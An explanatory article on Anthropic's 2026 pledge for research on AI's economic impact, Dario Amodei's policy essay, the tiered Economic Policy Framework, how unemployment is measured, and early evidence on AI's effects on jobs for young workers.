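# Anthropic's $200 million pledge for research on AI's economic impact, and the policies proposed with it

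## What Anthropic announced in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic, the artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes Claude, committed an initial $200 million to outside research on how to prepare workers and the economy for AI. It also published proposals for US policy on job loss. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy the same day. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start the San Francisco company in 2021. People use its Claude models as a chatbot, as a programming tool and inside other firms' software.

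In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

About a year before the June announcement, in May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). On 27 June 2025 Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program to support research on AI's economic effects and gather policy ideas (Albergotti, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, 2025). According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, AI's economic impact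 was barely on the federal policy agenda until 2026.

According to the dates in The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches 'Claude Corps' With $150M Pledge*, Anthropic submitted draft papers for its share sale on 1 June, nine days before it announced the research money. On 11 June it gave details of Claude Corps, a $150 million fellowship that will pay 1,000 people early in their careers to spend a year helping nonprofits use AI. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control order against the company on national security grounds. The research agenda for the $200 million followed on 22 July.

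### Who wrote what

Two of the texts from 10 June are titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. One is a first-person essay that Amodei, the chief executive, published on his own website. It covers five areas of policy, one of which is jobs and taxes. He promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals but gives no figure. In the other text, the company announces $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund (the research fund, from here on) and $150 million for the fellowship, $350 million in all.

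The proposals are in a third text, the Economic Policy Framework (the framework), which Anthropic (2026) published under the company's name. It matches policies to three levels of disruption, from about 5% unemployment to rates above any in US history. A companion document, the Advanced AI Framework, covers safety testing of AI models and has little to do with jobs.

Press reports tend to conflate Anthropic's announcement with Amodei's essay. Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, credits Amodei with announcing the $200 million, and a Semafor item attributes the whole set of proposals to him. The confusion is understandable, since he runs the company and the texts agree on most points, but there are differences. Anthropic proposes longer unemployment benefits and easier entry to licensed occupations, neither of which Amodei's essay mentions. The most contested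 subject is taxing AI to pay people an income. Amodei names two ways to raise the money, taxes on "relevant companies" and a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic lists more possible taxes but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the scenario in which the country would need them. Fortune's headline for an Associated Press story, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), therefore overstates the company's position. Anthropic said it was willing to pay its fair share and named levies on AI use as one candidate among several.

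### The condition in Amodei's essay

Many people will have seen the interpretation of the essay in the same Associated Press story. Huamani writes that Amodei expanded on his position that government "should promise economic support for those financially impacted by AI." An ordinary reader would take this to mean that anyone who loses income to AI should get public support, and that government should commit to this now.

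Amodei writes more narrowly that long-term income support will "likely be necessary" if job loss from AI turns out to be "large in magnitude and permanently drives down the demand for labor." Both conditions must hold, so a wave of layoffs as bad as a deep recession would not be enough if people found comparable work within a few years. Even then, he envisions support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", and he offers universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as one possible mechanism.

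Some coverage included the condition. Huamani mentions it later in the story, and the summary of Euronews' *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (2026) refers to taxes on AI firms that "could one day" fund a basic income.

The looser reading has some basis, though. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had already argued for redistribution through taxes, and Fortune (2026) quotes his warning to billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob." Some of the help he proposed in June also comes with no condition about permanence. He wants government to start soon on incentives that keep people in work, and to accept the cost. In his interview with Leath, he described such measures as help through "a bumpy but relatively usual transition" and said longer-term support was something "we need to talk about."

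Amodei's essay gives no number for "large" and no way to tell, while demand is falling, whether the fall is permanent or part of a long slump. This gap matters because the two can look alike for years.

### Displacement and the demand for labor

His condition depends on two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is displacement, which means losing a job, or the demand for one's work, because a technology now does it. If an accounting firm buys AI software that reconciles accounts and lets four of its ten bookkeepers go, those four are displaced. So is a freelance bookkeeper whose clients switch to the same software, even though nobody dismissed her. A bookkeeper whose employer shuts down after losing its biggest client to a rival is not displaced in this sense. Layoffs seldom have a single clear cause, which makes displacement hard to count.

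The demand for labor is the amount of work that employers want to pay for at a given wage. Suppose firms in a town replace 400 bookkeepers with AI while its clinics and builders hire 400 more people at similar pay. Some of the bookkeepers will be worse off, perhaps badly, but the town's demand for labor hasn't changed. If the clinics and builders also use AI and hire only 100 people, the town has 300 fewer jobs at the old wage. Employers might still hire some of the other 300 people for less money, so a fall in demand can lower pay without raising unemployment much.

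### What the unemployment rate leaves out

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger in its framework. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* gives the official rules for the rate, which the federal government calculates from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. People count as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. Workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count even if they have not looked for work. The rate is the unemployed as a share of the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

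If 95 of 100 people have jobs and the other five are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5%. If two of the five stop looking, they leave the labor force and the rate drops to 3.1% (three of 98), though nobody has found work. The rate also misses people whose work has shrunk, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, including a freelance bookkeeper with one remaining client.

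The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats attending a training course as a passive way of looking for work, and people who use only passive methods aren't counted as unemployed. A displaced worker who spends two months in a retraining program and sends out no applications is therefore counted as outside the labor force. A big enough training program could lower the unemployment rate before any trainee had a new job.

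The US unemployment rate fell for a bad reason in November 2026. It dropped by a tenth of a point to 4.0%, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. These figures should not be taken as a sign of AI's effects. The economist Dean Baker, whom Xinhua quotes in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that with net immigration near zero, the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. A tenth of a point is also only about 170,000 people, which is less than the sampling error of about 300,000 that the Bureau reports for its monthly count of the unemployed.

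Still, the unemployment rate was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework. It has since fallen, which is an improvement by the framework's main measure, but the labor force was shrinking at the same time. Anthropic also tells governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, though it sets no thresholds for any of them.

### AI exposure

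Unemployment figures show harm to workers only after it has happened, if they show it at all. Researchers who want an earlier sign look at AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it to do. For example, if AI could do seven of a bookkeeper's ten equal tasks and firms now use it for three, her exposure is 70% by the first measure and 30% by the second.

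The share of tasks AI could perform in theory can be much larger than the share it covers in practice. LatestLY's *Anthropic CEO Calls for Government Action Against AI Job Displacement* cites a March 2026 paper from Anthropic that put these shares at 94% and 33% for computer and mathematical occupations. Readers therefore need to know which of the two an exposure figure measures. Neither predicts layoffs, since a firm whose bookkeepers work faster may take on more clients and keep all its bookkeepers. Economists at Anthropic present their exposure measure as a way to identify vulnerable jobs before displacement is visible.

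### What a randomized trial is

The research fund is meant to find out what would help the people at risk, which a government can't learn just from knowing who they are. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) emphasizes randomized trials, which assign people or firms to a program by chance.

Suppose 2,000 displaced workers apply for a training course with 1,000 places. If the organizers pick the keenest applicants and those people later do well, nobody can tell whether the course helped or whether they would have found jobs anyway. If the organizers choose by lottery, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If 62% of those who won a place have work a year later, compared with 55% of those who didn't, the course very probably made the difference, because chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point gap between groups of this size.

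An important weakness of such a trial is that it compares people inside an economy that otherwise carries on as before. The 1,000 winners may have taken jobs that the losers would have got, in which case training everyone would achieve much less than the trial suggests. A result from a year of plentiful jobs also can't show how well the course would work when employers want far fewer people. Anthropic concedes something similar in its agenda. It says that trials alone might add only incremental evidence on some questions, and it offers to pay for more ambitious pilot projects too.

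### How the proposed policies fit together

The policies differ mainly in when they take effect and in their assumptions about the jobs still available. Suppose the displaced bookkeeper from the earlier example earned $60,000 a year.

After she loses her job, unemployment insurance replaces part of her wage for a limited time while she looks for work. If she then took a job at $45,000, wage insurance covering half the $15,000 drop in pay would add $7,500 a year until the benefit ran out. Training grants would help her qualify for a different kind of work. All of these programs are designed for someone who can eventually find another job.

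Other measures start earlier. A retention tax credit would reward her old firm for moving her into a new role when it brought in the software. This would slow layoffs and give her and the firm time to adjust. Shared ownership would start even earlier. Under the framework, she would have a capital account, which is an investment account that someone else pays into on her behalf. It might hold shares in AI companies, so that she gains something if they prosper. Such accounts grow slowly, and Anthropic says they do not cushion near-term displacement.

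Basic income isn't tied to a job. She would receive it whether or not she looked for work, and so would a neighbor whose job AI never touched. That makes it expensive, and hard to justify while most displaced people can still find decent work. It also conflicts with some of the other policies. Anthropic warns in the framework that measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie people's income more tightly to employment when there are fewer jobs.

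## Why Amodei says governments may have to support displaced workers

Amodei's case for income support starts with economic growth. In the second section of his June essay, he writes that governments have usually treated growth as fragile, so they have had to weigh any attempt to reduce inequality against the drag on growth from higher taxes or deficits. He thinks this was generally right but suspects that powerful AI will change it.

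Amodei argues that if AI can do most thinking work far better than people, it should speed up science, technology and the running of firms, and AI that helps to build better AI would speed them up further. Growth would then be fast and robust. But the same abilities would let AI replace human thinking in many occupations at once, much faster than earlier technologies changed the economy. He concludes that the disruption to jobs could be larger than before and might also last longer. The country could get stuck with very high growth and very high inequality. Government would then have little need to encourage growth, and the hard part would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits."

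The faster the economy grows, the more there is to share. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. Suppose an economy produces 100 units this year and workers receive 60. At 10% growth, it produces 195 seven years later. Even if workers' share has dropped from 60% to 45% by then, they receive 88 in total, up from 60, and the owners of capital receive 107, up from 40. Some workers will have lost their whole income, but the government could replace it by taxing the owners, who would still be much richer than before.

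Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, uses smaller numbers. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, he estimated that today's models, as they are used now, could add 1.8 percentage points to yearly labor productivity growth (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). The article puts the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth forecast at 1.7%, so the two together make about 3.5%. McCrory also described an extreme scenario in which labor's share of income falls by about 15 points from 60%. If that happened with growth of only 3.5%, the workers in the example would have 57 after seven years, slightly less than they started with, and there would be far less new wealth to tax.

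McCrory and Amodei can both be right, since McCrory's estimate covers current models and Amodei has much stronger ones in mind. But the old trade-off between growth and equality disappears only if those models arrive and the growth follows. In the framework, Anthropic also allows for a worse outcome, in which displacement coincides with inflation or a fiscal crisis. It would then give priority to measures that need no new spending.

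### His two clarifications and three kinds of policy

Amodei writes that people have misunderstood his view of lasting job loss more than almost anything else in the essay, and he wants to clarify two points.

Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and says that everyone should try to minimize or prevent it. He writes that Anthropic helps its customers find new products and revenue for their existing staff, so that they don't use AI only to cut costs. In January he wrote more frankly that the market would produce both kinds of use, and that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both. McCrory's team is now looking into whether Anthropic can steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he told the Harvard audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says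 Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

Amodei also thinks money solves only part of the problem. People need meaning, purpose and agency too, and he considers these "ultimately more important" than providing for people economically, so a basic income could meet everyone's economic needs and still leave the bigger problem unsolved. He is optimistic about solving it, and notes that people still devote their lives to chess and Go although machines play both better. But he thinks society has to work this out for itself, and that policy can mostly buy time by slowing job loss and supporting those it affects.

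He then names three kinds of policy. The first is better measurement, because governments could track displacement using data that Anthropic can't see. The second is incentives to keep people in work or move them into new jobs, such as wage insurance, retention tax credits and training grants. Amodei would "readily accept" their costs and inefficiencies because he expects productivity gains from AI to offset them. The third is long-term income support, if job losses prove large and demand for labor falls permanently.

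Monroe (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group. She writes that sweeping displacement, if it occurs, will call for policies other than unemployment insurance.

### Whether new jobs will appear again

Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, and people found others, which is the obvious objection to Amodei's view. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made this point by saying that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable if he could see it. Amodei accepts most of this history. In his January essay, he describes how machines took over farm work piece by piece. At first farmers produced more and earned more. Even when machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually the machines did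 nearly everything, and workers moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now a low single-digit percentage do.

He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI taking the same course, for four reasons:

- **Speed.** Within two years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. Workers and employers adjust more slowly than that.
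- **Breadth.** Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a person who loses one can often move to another. AI may disrupt all of them together, and it would probably be good at whatever new jobs appear.
- **Ability.** AI has tended to improve from the level of a mediocre worker upward. It may therefore hit people of lower intellectual ability in every field, and they can't retrain their way out of that.
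- **Gaps.** Older machines left gaps that people filled, such as loading the raw material. AI companies look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them.

Amodei says that the speed of AI progress makes the transition more painful but doesn't prevent an eventual recovery. His case for a permanent fall in demand for human labor rests mainly on the breadth of AI's abilities and the closing of the gaps in them. Together, these would make AI a general substitute for labor, meaning it could replace people in most kinds of work and leave them few other jobs to move to.

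McCrory found no job in the Labor Department's catalog of occupations for which Claude handles all the tasks, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. That is evidence about the models of mid-2026, while Amodei's argument is about future ones.

Amodei answers several other objections. He writes that slow adoption by firms would only delay job losses, and that startups may outcompete the slow firms. Physical work offers limited protection because AI will help to build and control robots. He is less certain about work that needs a human touch, but doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone.

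Economists' best argument against Amodei is comparative advantage, which means people can still have jobs even if AI is better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI system does accounts 1,000 times as fast as a bookkeeper and arranges care for elderly people ten times as fast. If computing power is limited, the system's owner earns more by using it for accounts, and the bookkeeper gets the care work.

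*What will remain for people to do* relies on this argument and adds that people may prefer some things done by humans and may want a human to make certain moral judgments. The research group Forethought goes further in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which says that in the most straightforward economic models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, because both sides gain from trade. The article acknowledges that wages could also fall to zero.

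Amodei replies that the logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even a small cost of dealing with a human could then make the trade not worthwhile, and wages might be very low in any case. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) supports the point about wages with a model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Some jobs may stay exclusively human, but wages converge to the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. If $2 of computing would do an hour of the bookkeeper's new job, she can't charge $30 for it. The limit on her wage would be higher if computing power were scarce and had other valuable uses.

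Even if the critics are right that work will remain, Amodei may still be right that many people would need support, because a job can pay too little to live on.

### From the 2025 forecast to the June essay

Amodei has made versions of this argument since at least May 2025, but his emphasis has shifted. When he gave Axios his forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, he described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. In a labor force of about 170 million, 10–20% unemployment would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work, compared with roughly 7 million in November 2026. The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so low unemployment today is evidence against only the early part of that period.

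In January 2026 Amodei repeated that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He also corrected people who thought he was describing the present, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

Amodei's tone changed in May, when he brought up the Jevons paradox at a press briefing alongside Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied this to work, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents this as a change in what Amodei says about jobs.

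Amodei had already used the 90% example in January, to describe a passing stage in the history of farming. The mechanism preserves jobs only if demand grows as fast as productivity. If each bookkeeper can serve ten times as many clients, demand for bookkeeping must grow tenfold to keep the same number employed. If demand only triples, seven in ten lose their work. At the briefing, Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain might see "this big disruption."

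By June Amodei was writing that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology." Lichtenberg calls this a re-escalation, which it is compared with May, but it is milder than the January essay, where Amodei bet strongly against a normal recovery. He also gives no unemployment figure or date in June. In a footnote, he refers readers to the January essay for the reasons why the Jevons effect and comparative advantage may not work quickly enough.

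His later remarks have been about the pace of AI development and deployment. In September he described AI's exponential progress as a "warning sign that we need to slow down," in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), though he was speaking about AI development in general. In December he said employment risks could affect how quickly the United States deploys AI, and he opposed a pause by the US industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

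Some people think these warnings are a form of advertising. An AI company benefits when customers believe its products can do the work of their staff. Amodei raised the charge himself in the Axios interview. He said critics accuse AI companies of "just hyping it up" and should ask themselves what happens if the companies are right. That reply is weak because it could be used to defend any forecast.

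Some of Amodei's ideas would cost Anthropic money. In an interview, he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone uses an AI model, and he pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. Still, a 3% tax might benefit an AI company if it prevented something harsher. Amodei used much the same reasoning in January when he warned billionaires about taxes.

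Self-interest could explain Amodei's milder remarks just as well as the alarm, so it doesn't show which is correct. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind in May because of the evidence, or that talk of a white-collar bloodbath had become too damaging while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. A July analysis by McCrory, who works for Amodei, is more informative. It found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far, and McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within the following year.

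### How the framework is built

Anthropic wrote the framework for a future it says it can't confidently forecast. The recommendations assume the spread of AI capabilities that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within roughly a year. They are meant to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt.

Anthropic's proposals begin with three foundations. The first is better measurement, through more money for statistical agencies, surveys designed for AI, and a requirement that AI developers (including Anthropic) and other firms report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workers. The second is a small government unit that would track AI's spread through the economy by sector and flag early signs of trouble. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US government created for the transition after the Second World War. The third is the systems that deliver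 help, above all state unemployment insurance, since some states took months to pay out emergency extensions during the pandemic. Without these foundations, government might notice a shock late and then be unable to get money to people.

Three tiers sit above the foundations. Tier 1 describes an economy with about 5% unemployment, where the headline figures look normal but people may be losing jobs and changing occupations faster than they can adapt. Tier 2 is a shock on the scale of a deep recession, with about 10% unemployment. Anthropic would then back expanded temporary income support, along with government rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. It argues that these would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

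In Tier 3, unemployment exceeds "historical peaks" while output reaches record levels, and a large share of the workforce needs lasting income. The framework has no percentage for this tier. TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese report, uses 25% in its headline, about the US rate in 1933, during the Great Depression. The highest rate since the modern monthly figures began in 1948 was nearly 15%, in April 2020. An unemployment rate of 18% would therefore be in Tier 3 if "historical peaks" covers only the period since 1948, but not if it includes the Depression.

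Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labor market settles down, from an enduring one, in which demand for human labor stays much lower. Government can withdraw support as jobs return after a temporary shock, but an enduring one requires something more permanent. Anthropic therefore warns that some early measures could make an enduring shock worse.

In a slump, wage insurance encourages a displaced bookkeeper to accept a lower-paid job, which may lead to a better one. If there are too few jobs at any wage, people who can't find work get nothing from it. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early tools if conditions move toward Tier 3, yet its Tier 3 proposals include wage insurance with higher caps and longer duration, alongside broader support for people without work. These two proposals seem to conflict, because the broader support would make people's income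 depend less on having a job, while wage insurance pays only people who have one.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) instead groups such policies by function, as brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. This grouping doesn't depend on an unemployment threshold, but it also gives government less guidance on when to act.

### What changed after October 2025

Anthropic had used a similar three-part grouping in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), which sorted nine policy ideas from economists and other experts by the severity of AI's effects. It described the groups without giving unemployment rates, and Anthropic said the ideas didn't necessarily represent its own positions.

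| Severity | Ideas of October 2025 | Framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Training grants; tax changes that favor keeping and training workers; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure | Tier 1: capital accounts, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, retention tax credits, training grants, job matching |
| Moderate | Adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or tokens | Tier 2: longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
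| Severe | Public wealth funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low-rate tax on business wealth | Tier 3: long-term income support and more public money for care and teaching; new taxes, basic income and wealth funds as options to study |

In June Anthropic endorsed the proposals in the first two tiers. It also dropped the October list's proposal for faster permits for data centers and power lines, which was the one closest to its business interests.

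Public wealth funds, which would give people a stake in AI, had been proposed as a response to severe disruption. A version of that idea, the capital account, is now in Tier 1 because investments need years to grow. Taxes on AI use were among the ideas for moderate disruption in October, but in June they appeared only as an option for Tier 3. A skeptic could fairly point out that this delays a tax on Anthropic's own product until unemployment has passed its historical peak. But Anthropic hadn't endorsed the October idea, which came from the economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek, and it had said even then that such taxes deserved serious study.

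### Testing the trigger

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" because the rate is widely understood, comes out regularly and, in Anthropic's view, directly captures the health of the labor market, though this last reason is doubtful.

If 17 million people are looking for work in a labor force of 170 million, about the size of the US one, the unemployment rate is 10% and the country is in Tier 2. If 5 million of them then give up and leave the labor force, the rate falls to 12 million out of 165 million, or about 7.3%. The same 17 million people still have no work, but the rate is now closer to the 5% of Tier 1 than to the 10% of Tier 2.

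People are more likely to give up after a long search, so the error would tend to grow as a crisis went on. Anthropic's description of Tier 3 includes people whose search for work "eventually stops."

Labor force participation, one of the other signals that Anthropic tells governments to watch, would fall in this case from 61.8% to 60%, given about 275 million people aged 16 and over. But participation also falls when people retire or stay in school, and Anthropic doesn't say how low it must fall to count. It also gives no rule for what to do when the signals conflict, how long a rate must last before a tier applies, or when government should return to a lower tier. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a useful addition, because it doesn't change when an unemployed person stops looking for work, and few people of that age have retired. McCrory already uses this measure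 in his analysis.

Wages also matter because, in an economy like Restrepo's, people could keep working while their pay fell toward the cost of the computing that could replace them. Unemployment might stay at 5%, keeping the country in Tier 1 even though many households needed income support.

The unemployment rate also can't show whether a shock will last. US unemployment fell from nearly 15% in April 2020 to below 7% by the end of that year. A permanent rise to 8% would be closer to what Anthropic means by an enduring change but wouldn't reach Tier 2.

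Finally, a financial crisis could push unemployment to 10% even if AI played no part. Longer unemployment benefits would be just as useful in that case, but limits on how fast firms replace people with AI would not address the cause. Before imposing such limits, government would need to know whether AI had taken over the work of the people losing their jobs.

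## What the evidence shows about AI and jobs so far

Economists have found no clear sign that AI has raised unemployment in the United States. They have found that fewer people in their early twenties now work in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

The monthly job figures can't settle whether AI is eliminating jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government also took 78,000 jobs off its estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). AI probably didn't cause most of the losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI, Rainey reports. The work of cooks, bartenders and dishwashers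 hardly appears in Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

To look for an effect of AI, researchers compare people in exposed occupations with people in other occupations.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to track monthly employment through September 2025. It groups occupations by AI exposure and workers by age. After generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The 16% estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm,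 so a bad year at one company shouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. Firms adjusted the number of jobs much more than pay, and the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work instead of assisting with it.

A relative decline can be larger than the actual loss of jobs. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young bookkeepers and 100 young care workers. If the number of care workers rises to 110 and the number of bookkeepers falls to 92, there are about 16% fewer bookkeepers than if their number had kept pace with care workers, but only eight bookkeeping jobs have been lost.

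Newer figures from the same research center, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), cover 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, it had fallen about 12% in the first group and risen about 7% in the second, a gap of about 18%. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

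In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and his co-authors revised their paper with data up to June. According to Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026), they put the employment gap for young workers at about 19% and describe it as a pattern in the data rather than a proven effect of AI. The gap had been about 15% in July 2025.

A gap of this size barely affects the national totals. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample in November 2022, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38%. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 3% of the workers were both young and highly exposed. An 18% shortfall among them comes to about 0.5% of all employment.

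The revision also weakens the original finding in some respects. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and that part of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. Most importantly, when the researchers account for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result now depends more on how they set up the model. The 16% figure from 2025 relied on that kind of adjustment.

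One possible reason for the difference from national surveys is that the Stanford researchers include only firms that stayed with ADP for the whole five years. Their sample would miss a young programmer who joined a startup founded in 2024. The data can show that established firms employ fewer young people in exposed jobs, but not whether newer firms have hired them.

Anthropic relies on this study in the opening lines of its framework, where it writes that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations "have seen weaker employment growth in recent years". Anthropic words this carefully and doesn't say that AI was the cause.

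### How Anthropic measures the use of Claude

Anthropic builds its own dataset, the Economic Index, from samples of conversations with Claude. The January 2026 edition drew on 2 million anonymized conversations from free and paid services, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Anthropic matches the conversations to a US government catalog of the tasks in about 800 occupations. It separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. About half of the use in the Claude app looks like automation, compared with about three quarters in the interface that firms use to build Claude into their own software.

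McCrory and a colleague at Anthropic turned these records into a measure of exposure in March 2026. A task counts if an AI model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. If firms hand two of a bookkeeper's ten equal tasks to Claude and let it help with two more, her exposure is 30%. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, while 30% of workers score zero.

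The index shows what people actually do with AI much better than surveys and expert guesses can, but it covers only one company's product. The payments firm Ramp found that 43.8% of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products in August 2026 and 39.8% paid for OpenAI's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Claude is especially popular for programming. If bookkeepers mostly use ChatGPT or an AI feature in their accounting software, the index will rate their work as less exposed than it is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same exposure measure, calls it "a proxy for AI use generally rather than a census of it."

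Even a complete record of how people use every AI product would not show what happens to workers. If a bookkeeper asks Claude to reconcile a set of accounts, the conversation looks the same whether she goes on to serve more clients or her employer lets a colleague go. Researchers need employment data to find out which happened.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

McCrory and his colleague therefore combined their exposure scores with the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with no exposure. If AI were displacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster in the exposed group after 2022. It rose slightly faster, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

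Their test could have detected a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would easily detect what they call a Great Recession for white-collar workers, in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. But the most exposed quarter of the US labor force is more than 40 million people, so AI could have put up to about 400,000 of them out of work without the test detecting it.

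They found flat unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but also some evidence of weaker hiring. Since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 have started jobs in these occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and it does not appear among workers over 25.

Hiring in an occupation can fall without raising unemployment in that occupation. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. She may instead have stayed in school or taken a job in a shop. So the Stanford finding about employment and Anthropic's finding about unemployment are compatible.

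In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) avoid relying on occupations by looking at all recent graduates. They studied June, July and August 2026, because many graduates enter the job market in summer and they think this was perhaps the first one in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This is good evidence against a general collapse in work for graduates, though it doesn't show whether they found the kind of work they had trained for.

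### Why slow hiring is hard to blame on AI

Suppose an accounting firm normally hires ten trainee bookkeepers a year. In 2021, when business was booming and borrowing was cheap, it hired twenty. Since 2023 it has hired five a year, and it now uses AI to reconcile accounts. The software may have replaced some of the trainees' work, but the firm may also still have surplus staff from 2021, or have put off opening a new office because loans became expensive. In each case the firm would probably cut hiring before it dismissed anyone, and young people would suffer most because they are looking for a first job.

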